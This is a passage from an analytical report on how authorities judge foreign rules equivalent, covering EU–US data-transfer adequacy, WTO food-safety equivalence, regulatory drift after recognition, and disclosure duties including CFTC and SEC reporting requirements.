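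In Schrems I the CJEU also held that review must be strict, because so many people's fundamental rights are at stake. This limits the Commission's freedom to use recognition as a bargaining chip, at least when it wants to grant recognition. In 2013 the Commission acknowledged that Safe Harbour could not continue in its existing form but did not revoke it, noting that revocation would harm member companies. The Court gave no weight to that harm when it ruled two years later. Because the Court may review its decisions, the Commission must also record its evidence. The Court struck down Safe Harbour because the necessary findings were missing, and Privacy Shield partly because the Commission's own findings described gaps in American law.

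Court control also has drawbacks. The CJEU can only uphold or strike down a decision, whereas the SEC could add a condition and the Commission can amend or suspend its own decisions. In Schrems II the Court allowed no transition period, so thousands of companies lost their legal basis for transfers on the day of the judgment. Standard contractual clauses remained valid, but each exporter had to check whether American law let the recipient honour them. Until the next adequacy decision three years later, individual companies had to make a version of the assessment that the Commission had just got wrong.

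Court review also depends on somebody suing, and Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four before they were struck down. Still, the judgments probably secured more from the United States than negotiation alone had. The Commission settled for an ombudsperson in 2016, but after losing in court it obtained a review body with binding powers.

### Whether the EU's own members meet the standard

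American critics have long complained of a double standard. EU law leaves national security largely to the member states, so the CJEU cannot review everything that French or German intelligence agencies do. Yet it examines American agencies closely when the Commission recognises US law. Sidley's *Essentially Equivalent* (2016) responded to Schrems I by comparing the two legal orders. A fair comparison needs an accurate account of the European side. If R(D) is what the Charter promises rather than what Europeans actually get, the foreign country must meet a higher standard than the member states do.

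The main reply is that the CJEU also holds EU and national laws to the Charter. In 2014 it struck down the EU's own directive requiring telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications, and Schrems I drew heavily on that judgment. Belgium has lost two data retention laws after CJEU rulings (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026, *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*). Its third, from 2022, is now before the Court. In September, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges in a non-binding opinion that EU law precludes several of the law's provisions (CJEU, 2026, *Retention of electronic communications data*).

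This answers only part of the complaint. The retention cases concern duties that governments place on telecoms companies. When a national agency intercepts communications itself, without imposing such a duty, EU privacy law generally does not apply. The country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but the CJEU does not enforce either against the agency. Member states can also fall short of EU law in practice. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups that oppose mass retention, say that Belgium's "targeted" retention covers almost the whole country.

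The double standard may favour the United States on one point. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, held that an independent body must authorise bulk interception at the outset. The ruling formally binds only the United Kingdom, but every EU member state is a party to the Convention the court was interpreting. For American agencies, the General Court accepted review afterwards instead, which is now one of Latombe's grounds of appeal.

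The European standard that foreign countries must match may also become less strict. Szpunar proposed that governments could require companies to retain everyone's communications records if strict technical separation prevented anyone from combining them to build a picture of a person's life. If the CJEU agrees, the Charter will permit more surveillance in Europe.

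## Equivalence of product and food safety rules in WTO law

The European Commission can refuse to recognise another country's financial rules even if they meet all its criteria. Governments have less freedom over imported food. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed by treaty to accept a foreign food safety measure once the exporting country proves that it achieves the importing country's chosen level of protection. This is in effect an outcome test. Members have reported few decisions under it, even though outcomes are often easier to measure in food safety than in finance or privacy.

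### Two treaty duties of different strength

Two WTO agreements that took effect in 1995 cover most product rules. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) deals with hazards in food and with pests and diseases of animals and plants. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) deals with most other mandatory product requirements, such as crash standards for cars.

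| | TBT Agreement, Article 2.7 | SPS Agreement, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Importing country's duty | Give "positive consideration" to accepting the foreign rule | Accept the foreign measure once the exporting country proves its case |
| Benchmark | The objectives of the importing country's own rule | The level of protection the importing country has chosen |
| Standard of proof | The importing country must be satisfied | The exporting country must demonstrate the result objectively |

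Article 2.7 gives a car exporter little assurance that an importing government will accept the crash standard of the exporter's home country. The government has to consider that standard, but it can decline if it is not satisfied that the standard adequately fulfils the objectives of the importing country's own rules. An objective such as passenger safety also does not specify how safe a car has to be.

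Article 4 is stricter on both points. Its benchmark is the "appropriate level of protection", in effect the risk the importing country is willing to accept. If the exporter's measure achieves that level, the importer must accept it even if it differs from the importer's own.

In *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, Delev and Greaves Siew (2024) read the duty as covering only individual measures. On their reading, recognition of whole inspection systems is voluntary. A country must also discuss a wider recognition agreement if another member asks, but it does not have to conclude one.

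### How an exporter proves its case

In 2001, the SPS Committee, which is open to all WTO members, adopted a decision on applying Article 4, and it revised the decision in 2004. Under the decision, the importing country should explain its measure, identify the risks involved and indicate its level of protection. It should normally respond to a request within six months.

For food, Codex Alimentarius' *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) fill in the details. Codex is the international body that sets food standards. Its procedure runs roughly as follows:

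1. The exporting country names the measure it wants to replace and asks what it is for.
2. The importing country explains the purpose and how the measure achieves its level of protection.
3. The importing country specifies, "as precisely as possible", an objective basis for comparing the two measures. The exporter can ask to discuss this basis, with the aim of agreeing on it.
4. The exporting country submits its evidence, such as a risk assessment.
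5. The importing country reviews the evidence and explains any concerns. The exporter can then supply more information or change its proposal.
6. The importing country announces its judgement within a reasonable period and gives reasons if it refuses.
7. The two countries try to resolve any remaining disagreement.

The guidelines do not explain how to carry out the last step. Their drafters discussed this at length and decided it was beyond the guidelines' scope, according to a meeting report published by the FAO, the UN's food agency. The exporter can bring a case at the WTO, but Delev and Greaves Siew think a panel could probably examine only whether the importer had judged the evidence in good faith.

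The exporter always bears the burden of proof. During the SPS Agreement negotiations, one delegation proposed shifting the burden to the importer if the exporter followed an internationally agreed standard, but Article 4 contains no such exception. This makes sense because the exporter knows its own factories and can collect data from them. But an exporter without the data loses even if its measure works. The rule therefore reduces wrongful acceptance but increases wrongful rejection, and it is hardest on poor countries with few laboratories.

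Prior experience with an exporting country can make equivalence easier to assess. The SPS Committee suggested a faster procedure for products that the importing country has bought for years, because the importing country already has information about them. Codex lets an importing country that knows and trusts the exporting country's food controls assess one measure without examining the rest of the system.

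### Four ways to make juice safe

Suppose Northland requires juice makers to use a heat treatment that kills 99,999 of every 100,000 cells of a harmful bacterium. (The US Food and Drug Administration requires the same reduction from most juice processors but lets them choose the treatment.) Three other countries want to sell juice to Northland.

Westland uses ultraviolet light, which leaves one bacterium in 16 alive, and then high pressure, which leaves one in 10,000 of those alive. Together the two steps reduce bacteria 160,000-fold, if pressure works equally well on the bacteria that survive the light. Eastland has copied Northland's heat treatment, but Eastland's fruit is dirtier. Southland has very clean fruit and uses pressure alone.

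| Country | Bacteria per 1,000 litres before treatment | Reduction | Bacteria left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 1,000,000 | 100,000-fold | 10 |
| Westland | 1,000,000 | 160,000-fold | About 6 |
| Eastland | 10,000,000 | 100,000-fold | 100 |
| Southland | 50,000 | 10,000-fold | 5 |

If Northland compares the text of the rules, only Eastland passes, and its juice is the most dangerous of the four. If Northland compares reductions in bacteria, Westland and Eastland pass. If it compares the bacteria left in the juice, Westland and Southland pass. The last measure is the best of the three because it describes the juice people drink, though it is still one step short of the final effect, the number of people who fall ill.

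Northland also has to say whether its limit applies to every batch or to the average. Food scientists measure reductions in powers of ten, so a 100,000-fold reduction is 5 and Westland's is about 5.2. Suppose Westland's batches are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.3. About a quarter of them will then contain more than 10 bacteria per 1,000 litres, but the average will be about 8. Westland therefore passes only if Northland's limit of 10 applies to the average. Codex asks countries to take such variability into account, but the exporter can't design its trials properly until it knows which limit it has to meet.

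### Declared and actual levels of protection

Equivalence is also harder to judge if Northland's own rule falls short of its declared level of protection. Suppose Northland has announced a limit of five bacteria per 1,000 litres, but its own heat treatment leaves 10. Westland's juice, with about six, is safer than Northland's but exceeds that limit.

On a literal reading of Article 4, Northland could refuse it. The legal scholar Joanne Scott has pointed out that this follows from *Australia – Salmon*, a 1998 case about an Australian import ban, in which WTO judges distinguished a country's measures from its level of protection. In the notation used earlier, the foreign measure would have to satisfy R(F) ≥ A, where A is the declared level of protection, even if the domestic result R(D) is lower than A.

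Delev and Greaves Siew argue that the exporter should have to match only what the importer's own measure achieves, R(F) ≥ R(D). Otherwise, a country could keep out foreign food by announcing a level of protection that its own producers do not meet. The SPS Committee's decision supports this view by advising importers to accept a measure that has "the same effect in achieving the objective" as their own. Codex also lets exporters show equivalence this way. But neither text is binding, so an importer could still defend the literal reading.

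### What the panel said in *US – Poultry (China)*

The main WTO ruling on Article 4 came from a dispute in which the importing country never finished its assessment. The United States accepts poultry only from countries whose inspection systems its agriculture department has found equivalent. China had applied for this recognition, but in 2009 Congress barred the department from spending money on any rule that would let in Chinese poultry. This provision, Section 727, stopped the procedure without any finding about China's inspection system.

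China challenged Section 727 under several provisions of the SPS Agreement, but not under Article 4. The United States replied that only Article 4 should apply because the measure concerned equivalence. In 2010 the panel held that Article 4 does not displace Articles 2 and 5, which require a country to base its food safety measures on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. The United States had no risk assessment to support Section 727, and the panel found breaches of both articles, according to the summary on the legal portal InforMEA.

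According to Delev and Greaves Siew, the panel held that the SPS Committee's decision "does not determine the scope of Article 4" but does expand on members' own understanding of it. This part of the ruling is harder to follow, so an exporter can cite the decision in a dispute but can't know how much weight it will carry.

The ruling makes it harder to block an application for purely political reasons. But the panel did not have to decide what an exporter must prove or when an importer may reject its evidence, because China had made no claim under Article 4. The WTO (2010) reported that the United States complained that the relationship between equivalence reviews and the rest of the agreement deserved "a more careful analysis".

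Regan (2012) also criticised the panel for leaving the most interesting issues undiscussed. The United States justified its measure by saying that China could not enforce its own food safety rules, and no earlier panel had dealt with such a case. Laboratory tests of whether pressure kills bacteria cannot show whether inspectors will make factories apply it every day. It is unclear what kind of scientific evidence a country should need before it can refuse food because of poor enforcement abroad.

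### How often countries report equivalence

Delev and Greaves Siew found only 11 notifications of equivalence in the WTO's records up to January 2024. The United States made eight, and the Dominican Republic, New Zealand and Panama made one each. Their abstract gives a figure of 36 recognition decisions since 1995 but does not explain the difference. In 2023, one of the 1,994 notifications that members sent the WTO about food safety and animal and plant health reported a recognition of equivalence (WTO 2024).

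These figures understate how common recognition is. The United States, for example, imports meat from far more than eight countries, each of which had to show that its inspection system was equivalent. But there is other evidence that exporters struggle to obtain recognition. Members had raised 575 trade concerns in the SPS Committee by January 2024, and 57 of them involved equivalence. In 23 of those, a developing country complained about a developed one.

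### When the importer will not state its level of protection

The method works best for a single treatment aimed at a known hazard. In the juice example, both countries can count the same bacteria, and an exporter can run trials before it applies. Codex expects comparisons of specific requirements like this to be largely quantitative. For what it calls infrastructure, such as food laws and enforcement systems, it expects a qualitative comparison, which raises the same difficulties that financial regulators have in assessing foreign supervision. There is no obvious measure, comparable to a bacterial count, of how well an inspectorate works or of whether a company's published safety report has left its readers better informed.

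Even when a hazard can be measured, an exporter needs to know how much risk the importing country accepts. In *Australia – Salmon*, Australia described its level of protection as very conservative, aimed at reducing risk to very low levels but not to zero. An exporter cannot tell from this whether one diseased fish in a million would be too many. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, held that countries have an implicit duty to determine their level of protection. They may express it in words instead of numbers, but not so vaguely that the SPS Agreement becomes impossible to apply. If a country does not determine its level, or does so too vaguely, a panel can infer it from the measure itself. The exporter would then have a level to meet, but only after a lawsuit, and Delev and Greaves Siew note that panels have not applied this approach consistently.

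Governments have reasons to stay vague about the level of protection they require. A minister who announced an acceptable number of food poisoning cases would be easy to attack. A precise level would also help exporters identify domestic foods that miss it, and the SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary differences in protection that result in discrimination or disguise a restriction on trade. Without a precise level, nobody knows how much evidence is enough, so a government that wants to shelter its farmers can always reject the evidence as insufficient.

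It is not clear how many requests fail for this reason. Delev and Greaves Siew mainly blame the exporter's burden of proof, the importer's broad right to refuse and a lack of trust between regulators. These explanations are compatible, because a vague target makes the exporter's burden heavier and lets an importer act on its distrust without justifying it.

Equivalence can fail even when the safety target is clear. The EU bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones and accepts no avoidable risk from the residues, while the United States considers the beef safe. No way of using the hormones could satisfy the EU, so exporters of treated beef cannot show equivalence. In 2009 the two sides settled on an import quota for beef from untreated cattle.

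Countries can avoid having to prove equivalence by adopting the same rules. In November 2026 the EU and the UK concluded a deal under which the UK will follow EU food safety rules again (Whitworth, 2026, *EU and UK agree to cut food safety controls*). The deal should make it easier to move animals and animal products between them. British producers will not have to prove that different methods work equally well, but the UK will give up much of its freedom to choose its own methods.

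## Checking foreign rules after they have been recognised

When the UK left the EU, it kept the EU's data protection law almost unchanged, which made it fairly easy for the European Commission to find British protection adequate in 2021. The UK then began to amend that law. A recognition decision is based on the rules and institutions in place when it is made, and either jurisdiction can change them afterwards. Regulatory drift is any later change, in law or in practice, that weakens the original finding.

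### Three sources of drift

Three kinds of change can turn a pass under the outcome test, R(F) ≥ R(D) − t, into a failure.

The foreign country may change its rules. In 2013, applicants told the CFTC that the EU was already negotiating a replacement for MiFID, the source of many of the European provisions the agency accepted. The replacement took effect in January 2018.

A country can also lose recognition without relaxing its rules, if the assessing authority raises its own standard. The EU tightened its rules on credit rating agencies in 2013. In July 2019 the European Commission repealed its equivalence decisions on those agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because their rules did not meet the newer standard.

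Finally, R(F) can fall while the text of the foreign rules stays the same, for instance when an inspectorate loses half its staff. This kind of drift is the hardest to notice because nobody has to publish an amendment.

### Five tools for catching it

| Tool | Example | Who has to notice the change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | CFTC | The applicant (2013) or the dealers (2024) | Firms keep relying on the finding |
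| Orders that follow foreign law as amended | SEC | The dealer, then the SEC | The new foreign rule counts automatically |
| Monitoring | EU financial equivalence | The EU's supervisory authorities | Recognition continues |
| Periodic review | GDPR | The Commission | Recognition continues |
| Expiry date | UK data adequacy | The Commission | Recognition ends |

In its 2013 notice on EU trading rules, the CFTC said it expected the applicant to report material changes, including changes in supervision, and warned that such changes might invalidate its finding. For some other countries, a bank had this duty, and it had little reason to report a change that could end the finding. A dealer also could not easily tell whether a particular change had already invalidated the finding.

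For its later capital determinations, the CFTC (2024) required foreign dealers to report changes to their home rules. The dealers follow those rules every day, so they will know when the rules change, but they have an interest in keeping recognition. They must also send the agency monthly and annual financial reports and notify it of events such as a significant fall in their surplus capital. The agency could therefore see worse results even if no law had changed.

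The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2020) for Germany relies on German and EU laws as "amended or superseded from time to time". When the EU amends a rule, a dealer follows the new version and keeps its substituted compliance without a new finding by the SEC. Otherwise the dealer might have to choose between the current law at home and an outdated version named in the American order. But a weaker rule takes effect under the order as easily as a stronger one. To prevent dealers from relying on a weaker rule, the SEC has to learn of the change, usually from the foreign authority, and then amend or withdraw the order.

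A dealer's breach does not automatically revoke the order. After the penalty against MUFG Securities EMEA, for example, other UK dealers could still use substituted compliance. Several similar cases might indicate that home supervision had weakened, but the SEC would have to draw that conclusion itself.

In EU finance, a reform that took effect in 2020 requires the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities) to monitor countries whose rules the EU has recognised as equivalent. They review each country's rules, supervision, enforcement and markets to check whether it still meets the criteria. This covers all the ways a foreign regime can weaken. But the authorities' annual reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much of this weakening they detect.

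The GDPR requires the Commission to monitor continuously the countries it has recognised as adequate, and to review new adequacy decisions at least every four years. If a review is late, the country keeps its recognition. The Commission's report on the decisions that predate the GDPR was due in May 2020 and came out in January 2024, and data flowed freely in the meantime. When a decision has an expiry date, recognition ends unless the Commission acts to extend it.

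### The UK's data law, 2021–2025

The European Commission's 2021 adequacy decision for the UK was the first to have an expiry date. The Commission set it at 27 June 2025 because it expected the UK to develop its own regime. In October 2024 the British government introduced a bill to amend its data protection law, which completed its passage through Parliament eight days before the deadline. The Commission wanted to assess the final text, so it extended the decision by six months. It renewed the decision on 19 December 2025, eight days before the extension ended.

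*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) treats the 2021 findings as still valid where nothing relevant has changed, and examines the changes one by one, including the 2025 act and several earlier reforms.

| Change in the UK | Why the Commission accepted it |
|---|---|
| Organisations can use data for listed public interests, such as preventing crime, without weighing them against the person's interests in each case | The list is closed and excludes commercial purposes, public authorities cannot use it for their own tasks, and the use must still be necessary and proportionate |
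| References to fundamental rights now mean rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, not EU rights | British law gives effect to the Convention, which protects privacy and fair trials |
| Ministers can add categories of sensitive data | They cannot remove the existing ones |
| Intelligence services get a lighter procedure for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy | An independent judicial commissioner normally has to approve, and more sensitive datasets still need a warrant |
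| A new Information Commission will replace the existing regulator | Its role and functions stay the same |

The Commission used the list of amendments to decide where to look, but it did not apply a rule-by-rule test. Where an amendment departed from the GDPR, as the first change in the table plainly does, the Commission asked whether protection was still essentially equivalent.

It also had some evidence of how oversight worked in practice. The tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance received more than 400 cases in 2023. It had recently ruled against several police forces and the security service MI5, and its remedies included ordering the destruction of unlawfully obtained material. Inspectors who examined the reasons GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, gave for using bulk interception found most of them sound but some poorly argued on proportionality. Such evidence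 is more useful than a list of the tribunal's powers because it shows that the powers are used.

Rules need checking even when their text hasn't changed, because courts could gradually come to interpret them differently. British courts, for example, have not had to interpret inherited EU rules in line with the general principles of EU law since the end of 2023. The Commission noted this and answered that, for provisions the UK has not modified, the relevant courts must still follow the CJEU's case law from before the end of the Brexit transition. That requirement limits the problem for now, but it does not cover questions the CJEU has decided since the transition ended.

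Reviews can also extend recognition. The 2021 decision excluded data used for immigration control because an English court had just found the UK's exemption of such data from some privacy rights unlawful. The government rewrote the exemption, lost in court again in December 2023 and brought a third version into force in March 2024. The Commission then removed the exclusion.

The renewed decision lasts until 27 December 2031, with a review at least every four years. The UK should promptly report material changes in law or practice. If protection may no longer be adequate, the Commission is to ask the UK to fix the problem within a period of up to three months, which it can extend. After that it can start the procedure to suspend, repeal or narrow the decision, and in urgent cases it can act immediately.

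The expiry date forced the Commission to publish a detailed reassessment, and it probably gave British ministers a reason to keep their reforms modest. But the threat of expiry was weaker than it looked, because the Commission postponed the date when it became inconvenient. The Commission has done the same with its time-limited recognition of British clearinghouses.

### A US oversight board with one member

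The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examines how US counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. In Executive Order 14086, the basis of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, the President encourages the board to review the complaints system for Europeans each year and certify publicly whether the system follows the order. Travis LeBlanc, a former member, told Just Security that Europeans relied substantially on the board's independent reporting for assurance about American safeguards.

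In January 2025 President Trump ordered the three members chosen by Democrats to resign, as Fortune (2025) reported. After their removal, the five-seat board had one member, two short of a quorum. LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten, sued and won in May, according to Newsday (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The appeal still appeared undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board.

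None of this changed the text of the executive order or the Commission's adequacy decision. The board's staff still published a report on surveillance safeguards in September 2025 and another on Section 702 the following April. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a board spokesperson who said staff were following rules that the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The board had gone without a quorum for long periods before, but this time it lost its quorum because the President removed members. A President who can do that at will can influence what the remaining member is willing to publish. Campaigners at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology dismissed the April report for that reason. Both groups have long wanted tighter limits on Section 702, but their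 complaint about the board's structure is accurate.

The complaints system's results give little evidence of how much harm the removals did. The system opened in July 2023, and in November 2025 the PCLOB (2025) stated that it had received one qualifying complaint, which was still pending, so the board could not yet review or certify the process. One qualifying complaint in 28 months might mean that American agencies rarely break the rules, or that Europeans do not know about the system or do not trust it. Newman (2026) reported in *Handling of EU data-transfer complaints under review by US oversight board* that by April 2026 the board was reviewing how officials handle complaints, but a review based on one case cannot show much about how well the system works.

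The Commission's review schedule did not help, because the first review meeting on the framework took place in July 2024, six months before the removals, and the GDPR allows up to four years between reviews. In *Latombe*, the General Court could not consider the removals either, because it judged the framework as it stood in 2023.

*Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, is a further institutional change. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, pointed out in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the adequacy decision explicitly says the President can remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which is no longer true. According to Duball, a Commission official replied in November that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

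Schrems's group, noyb (2026), argues that the Data Protection Review Court cannot be independent either, because if Congress cannot create an independent executive body, a President cannot create one by internal order. Propp and Swire (2026) disagree and think the complaints system survives. The two cases do differ, since *Slaughter* concerned limits that Congress placed on the President, while the review court's protections come from the executive itself, which can also revoke them.

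### Which test notices drift

The record-keeping example makes it easier to compare the tests. Suppose Northland has accepted Westland's archive, which scored 98 against a minimum of 93.

Westland then moves the filing deadline from the end of the day to noon the next day. If Northland keeps a rule-by-rule record, its officials will see at once which line has changed, but will spend time establishing that the change makes no difference. If Northland relies on an outcome finding instead, that finding can remain valid without any work by its officials.

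Suppose Westland cuts the archive's budget and the score falls by two points a year, to 96, 94 and then 92. The regime now fails, but no rule has changed, so the rule-by-rule record shows nothing wrong. The outcome finding also looks sound unless Northland repeats the measurement. If Northland samples 100 trades, the typical error is about two points, as large as a year's decline. With 2,000 trades, the error would be about half a point.

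Northland also needs to compare each new score with its fixed minimum. If it checks only that Westland's score is within three points of last year's, Westland can lose up to three points every year and still pass, even after its score falls below the minimum.

Officials are therefore more likely to notice a change in the text of foreign rules if they keep a rule-by-rule record, and a change in practice if they repeat an outcome test. The worst option is to measure outcomes once and never again, because officials then have neither a changed line of text nor a falling score to investigate.

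For institutions such as the PCLOB, where results are scarce, the authority can record the facts its finding depends on and check them regularly, such as how many members are in post, who can dismiss them and how many complaints they have decided. Talus could identify the affected part of the adequacy decision within weeks because the Commission had recorded the rule on dismissal. Her case would have been harder to make if the Commission had written only that American enforcement was effective as a whole.

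### How often reviews end recognition

No one seems to have published a count of reviews and their results across these systems, but repeal is clearly rare. In January 2024 the Commission kept all 11 adequacy decisions that predated the GDPR. Its first review of the Data Privacy Framework, in 2024, ended with recommendations, such as common guidance from American and European authorities, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. The UK review ended in a renewal. In finance, the clearest withdrawals on regulatory grounds are the five credit-rating repeals of 2019. Swiss stock-exchange equivalence also lapsed that year, but for political reasons.

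Reviews can be useful even if they rarely lead to repeal, because a country may fix a problem to avoid losing recognition. During the review that ended in 2024, Israel adopted special rules to protect data arriving from Europe. But the American cases suggest that the Commission is also reluctant to act on what it finds. Privacy Shield passed three annual reviews before the CJEU struck it down in 2020. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) predicts that the Commission will not repeal the current decision over *Slaughter* either, and that the CJEU is the greater threat to it.

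## What a disclosure duty is meant to achieve

An outcome test is hard to apply to a disclosure duty, which is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or to an authority. EU and US laws on frontier AI developers contain several such duties. The information is worth little unless someone can use it, so it matters who receives it. A dealer with enough capital protects its American clients whether a regulator in Paris or one in Washington checked the figures. But if the dealer sends a report only to the authorities in Paris, nobody in Washington learns anything from it.

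### How disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American disclosure systems to find out why some work better than others. They describe a cycle of six steps, which Los Angeles County's restaurant grades illustrate:

1. **The government imposes a duty.** In 1997 the county decided that restaurants must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window.
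2. **New information appears.** The grade reflects an inspector's 100-point checklist.
3. **Readers take it in.** Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat.
4. **Readers act on it.** Some avoid restaurants with a C.
5. **The firm notices.** Owners of C-rated restaurants see their revenue fall.
6. **The firm responds.** They clean their kitchens.

The cycle can break at any step. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and recommended that hospitals disclose serious ones. By 2004 the states' disclosure systems had not made patients safer, according to Fung and colleagues. It can take an expert investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Patients also tend to choose a hospital on their doctor's advice, and insurance or distance may leave them few alternatives.

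Readers can also act on information without advancing the law's purpose. Congress required nutrition labels partly to reduce heart disease. If shoppers use the labels to choose low-calorie biscuits that are high in saturated fat, the labels affect what they buy, but Fung and colleagues would not call them effective.

Firms sometimes respond to a disclosure duty before anyone has read their disclosures. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before they first had to publish their figures. An authority that judged the duty by counting readers would have missed this effect.

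### Which result to measure

An authority could assess only conduct, meaning whether firms publish the required report, but this would be little better than a rule-by-rule test because a firm can publish a report that nobody understands. It could instead look at the final effect, such as fewer cases of food poisoning, but this is very hard to attribute to disclosure. Early research credited the Los Angeles grades with a significant drop in hospital admissions for food-related illness. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found that the result did not hold up, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began.

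The most practical measure, between these two, is what the intended readers can learn from the reports and whether they can act on it. An authority can divide this into six parts, and Fung, Graham and Weil give an example of failure in each. The examples come from the 2004 paper, *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), and "Targeted Transparency in the Information Age", a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*.

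| Part of the outcome | What to check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Can the intended readers obtain the information? | Some records of disciplinary action against American doctors stayed in county courthouses |
| Content | What can readers learn from it? | Hospitals that must report only some risks to patients may let the others grow |
| Timing | Does it arrive before readers have to decide? | American election candidates generally did not disclose their funding in real time |
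| Reliability | Would anyone notice a false or missing figure? | Few people are present when a medical error occurs |
| Comparability | Can readers compare one firm with another? | Reports on contaminants in American drinking water lack comparable measures |
| Use | Can readers do anything with what they learn? | Workers who learn of hazardous chemicals may be unable to change jobs or conditions |

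An authority can check most of these parts by reading the foreign law and a sample of reports, but it has to check whether they hold for its own readers. This makes public disclosure easier to recognise than confidential disclosure. If Westland's companies publish their reports online, people in Northland can read them too, provided they understand the language. If the companies send the reports in confidence to Westland's regulator, Northland doesn't receive them unless the regulator passes them on.

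Strength in one part often cannot make up for failure in another. Perfectly comparable figures are useless to a patient who receives them after the operation. The Transparency Policy Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a summary of the same researchers' work, warns that out-of-date, inaccurate or useless information is "often worse than no information at all". It makes sense to set a minimum for each part, as EU data protection law does with its core elements, and to allow some trade-offs above it. For example, some dealers send the SEC unaudited monthly financial reports, which are less reliable than audited ones but reach the agency sooner.

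An authority could also test readers directly. Suppose Northland lists 20 questions that a reader of safety reports should be able to answer. It gives one group of readers a set of domestic reports and a similar group a set from Westland. If the first group answers 16 questions correctly on average and the second answers 15, Westland passes under a tolerance of two questions. This test would measure R(D) and R(F) for the immediate output of the duty, but it would not show whether the reports were true.

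### The CFTC's demand for direct access

Financial regulators have faced a version of this problem as readers of disclosures themselves. In its 2013 determination on EU trading rules, the CFTC asked whether the information relevant to American oversight would be "directly available" to it and to any US banking regulator responsible for the dealer. It stated that a dealer's duty to give comprehensive information to its home regulator could not be the basis for finding the rules comparable. The CFTC called direct access to a dealer's books and records a core requirement and made it a condition of registration.

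In its guidance that July, the CFTC had gone further on the data that dealers report to repositories about each swap. A foreign dealer trading with a non-American counterparty could in principle report under its home rules, but only if the CFTC had direct access to all the reported data in the foreign repository. This meant at least real-time electronic access, with no legal obstacles.

In addition to requiring access to the data, the CFTC expected to carry out "a detailed comparison and technical analysis" to determine whether it could use the data both alone and in combination with data from other repositories. The repository had to hold every relevant transaction, and the data had to be similar enough to compare and add together.

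Suppose a bank has sold $3 billion of protection against a company's default in swaps recorded in New York, and another $4 billion in swaps recorded abroad. If the foreign repository withholds the bank's name, the CFTC will see $3 billion of exposure instead of $7 billion. This could happen because some countries' privacy laws forbid a firm to disclose its counterparty's identity, sometimes even with the counterparty's consent.

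Deutsche Bank objected that comparability should depend only on the foreign country's regulation, not on the CFTC's access to information. That argument works for a rule such as trade confirmation, which can reduce risk without the CFTC seeing any documents. It is weak for reporting, because the CFTC wanted the data to find concentrations of risk. The Japanese Bankers Association objected more persuasively that the CFTC did not need access to information about swaps in which neither party was American. But a dealer that loses heavily on those swaps may be unable to pay its American counterparties, so the CFTC still had reason to want complete information about each registered dealer.

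The CFTC ruled out substituted compliance for large trader reports. These reports cover swaps that are economically equivalent to US futures on physical commodities, and the agency considered the reports essential for monitoring those markets.

The CFTC never had to show in its 2013 determinations how the technical comparison would work. It put off assessing reporting to repositories, and it declined to assess the EU on real-time public reporting because it thought the EU had no such rules. The guidance is therefore good evidence of what the agency thought it needed, but not of how strictly it would have judged a foreign repository.

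### The line items the SEC still requires

The SEC put a similar policy into practice. Foreign dealers that use substituted compliance for financial reporting must still send the agency regular figures on their finances and operations. In an October 2021 order, the SEC required them to fill in selected lines of the FOCUS Report, the form that American brokers and dealers use, and file it through a dedicated electronic system.

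SIFMA and Deutsche Bank asked the SEC to accept other reports, or extracts from what dealers already filed at home. The agency refused for practical reasons. Its filing system accepts only the form's numbered lines. If each firm used its own format, staff would have to merge the data by hand, and the data would still have gaps wherever a foreign form had no matching line. The SEC wanted to compare firms and identify trends across the industry, as well as monitor individual dealers.

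The two also wanted dealers to report as often as they did at home, typically every quarter. SIFMA asked for a deadline at least 14 days after the home deadline. The SEC replied that some of the information would then be several months old. It kept monthly reports for dealers without a US banking regulator and quarterly reports for the rest. But it gave both groups 35 days to file, up from 17 business days for monthly reports and 30 calendar days for quarterly ones.

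The SEC was more flexible about content. Dealers need to complete only a limited set of lines, using information they already produce. They can follow their home accounting rules if they name those rules on the form. They can also follow home practice on whether to include subsidiaries in the figures and how to calculate their Basel capital. The SEC reasoned that the capital calculations should be similar because the Basel standard is international.

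The agency described the short list of lines as an initial arrangement and said it would consider whether it needed more. The SEC's *Amended and Restated Order Specifying the Manner and Format of Filing* replaced the first order in December 2024 and kept the same approach. A list of items is precise but has to be kept up to date, and the SEC needed a new order mainly because it had changed its own form, for instance by merging separate lines for goodwill and other intangible assets into one. The SEC (2025) then postponed the compliance dates for some of the changes by a year.

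### Two reports with the same headings

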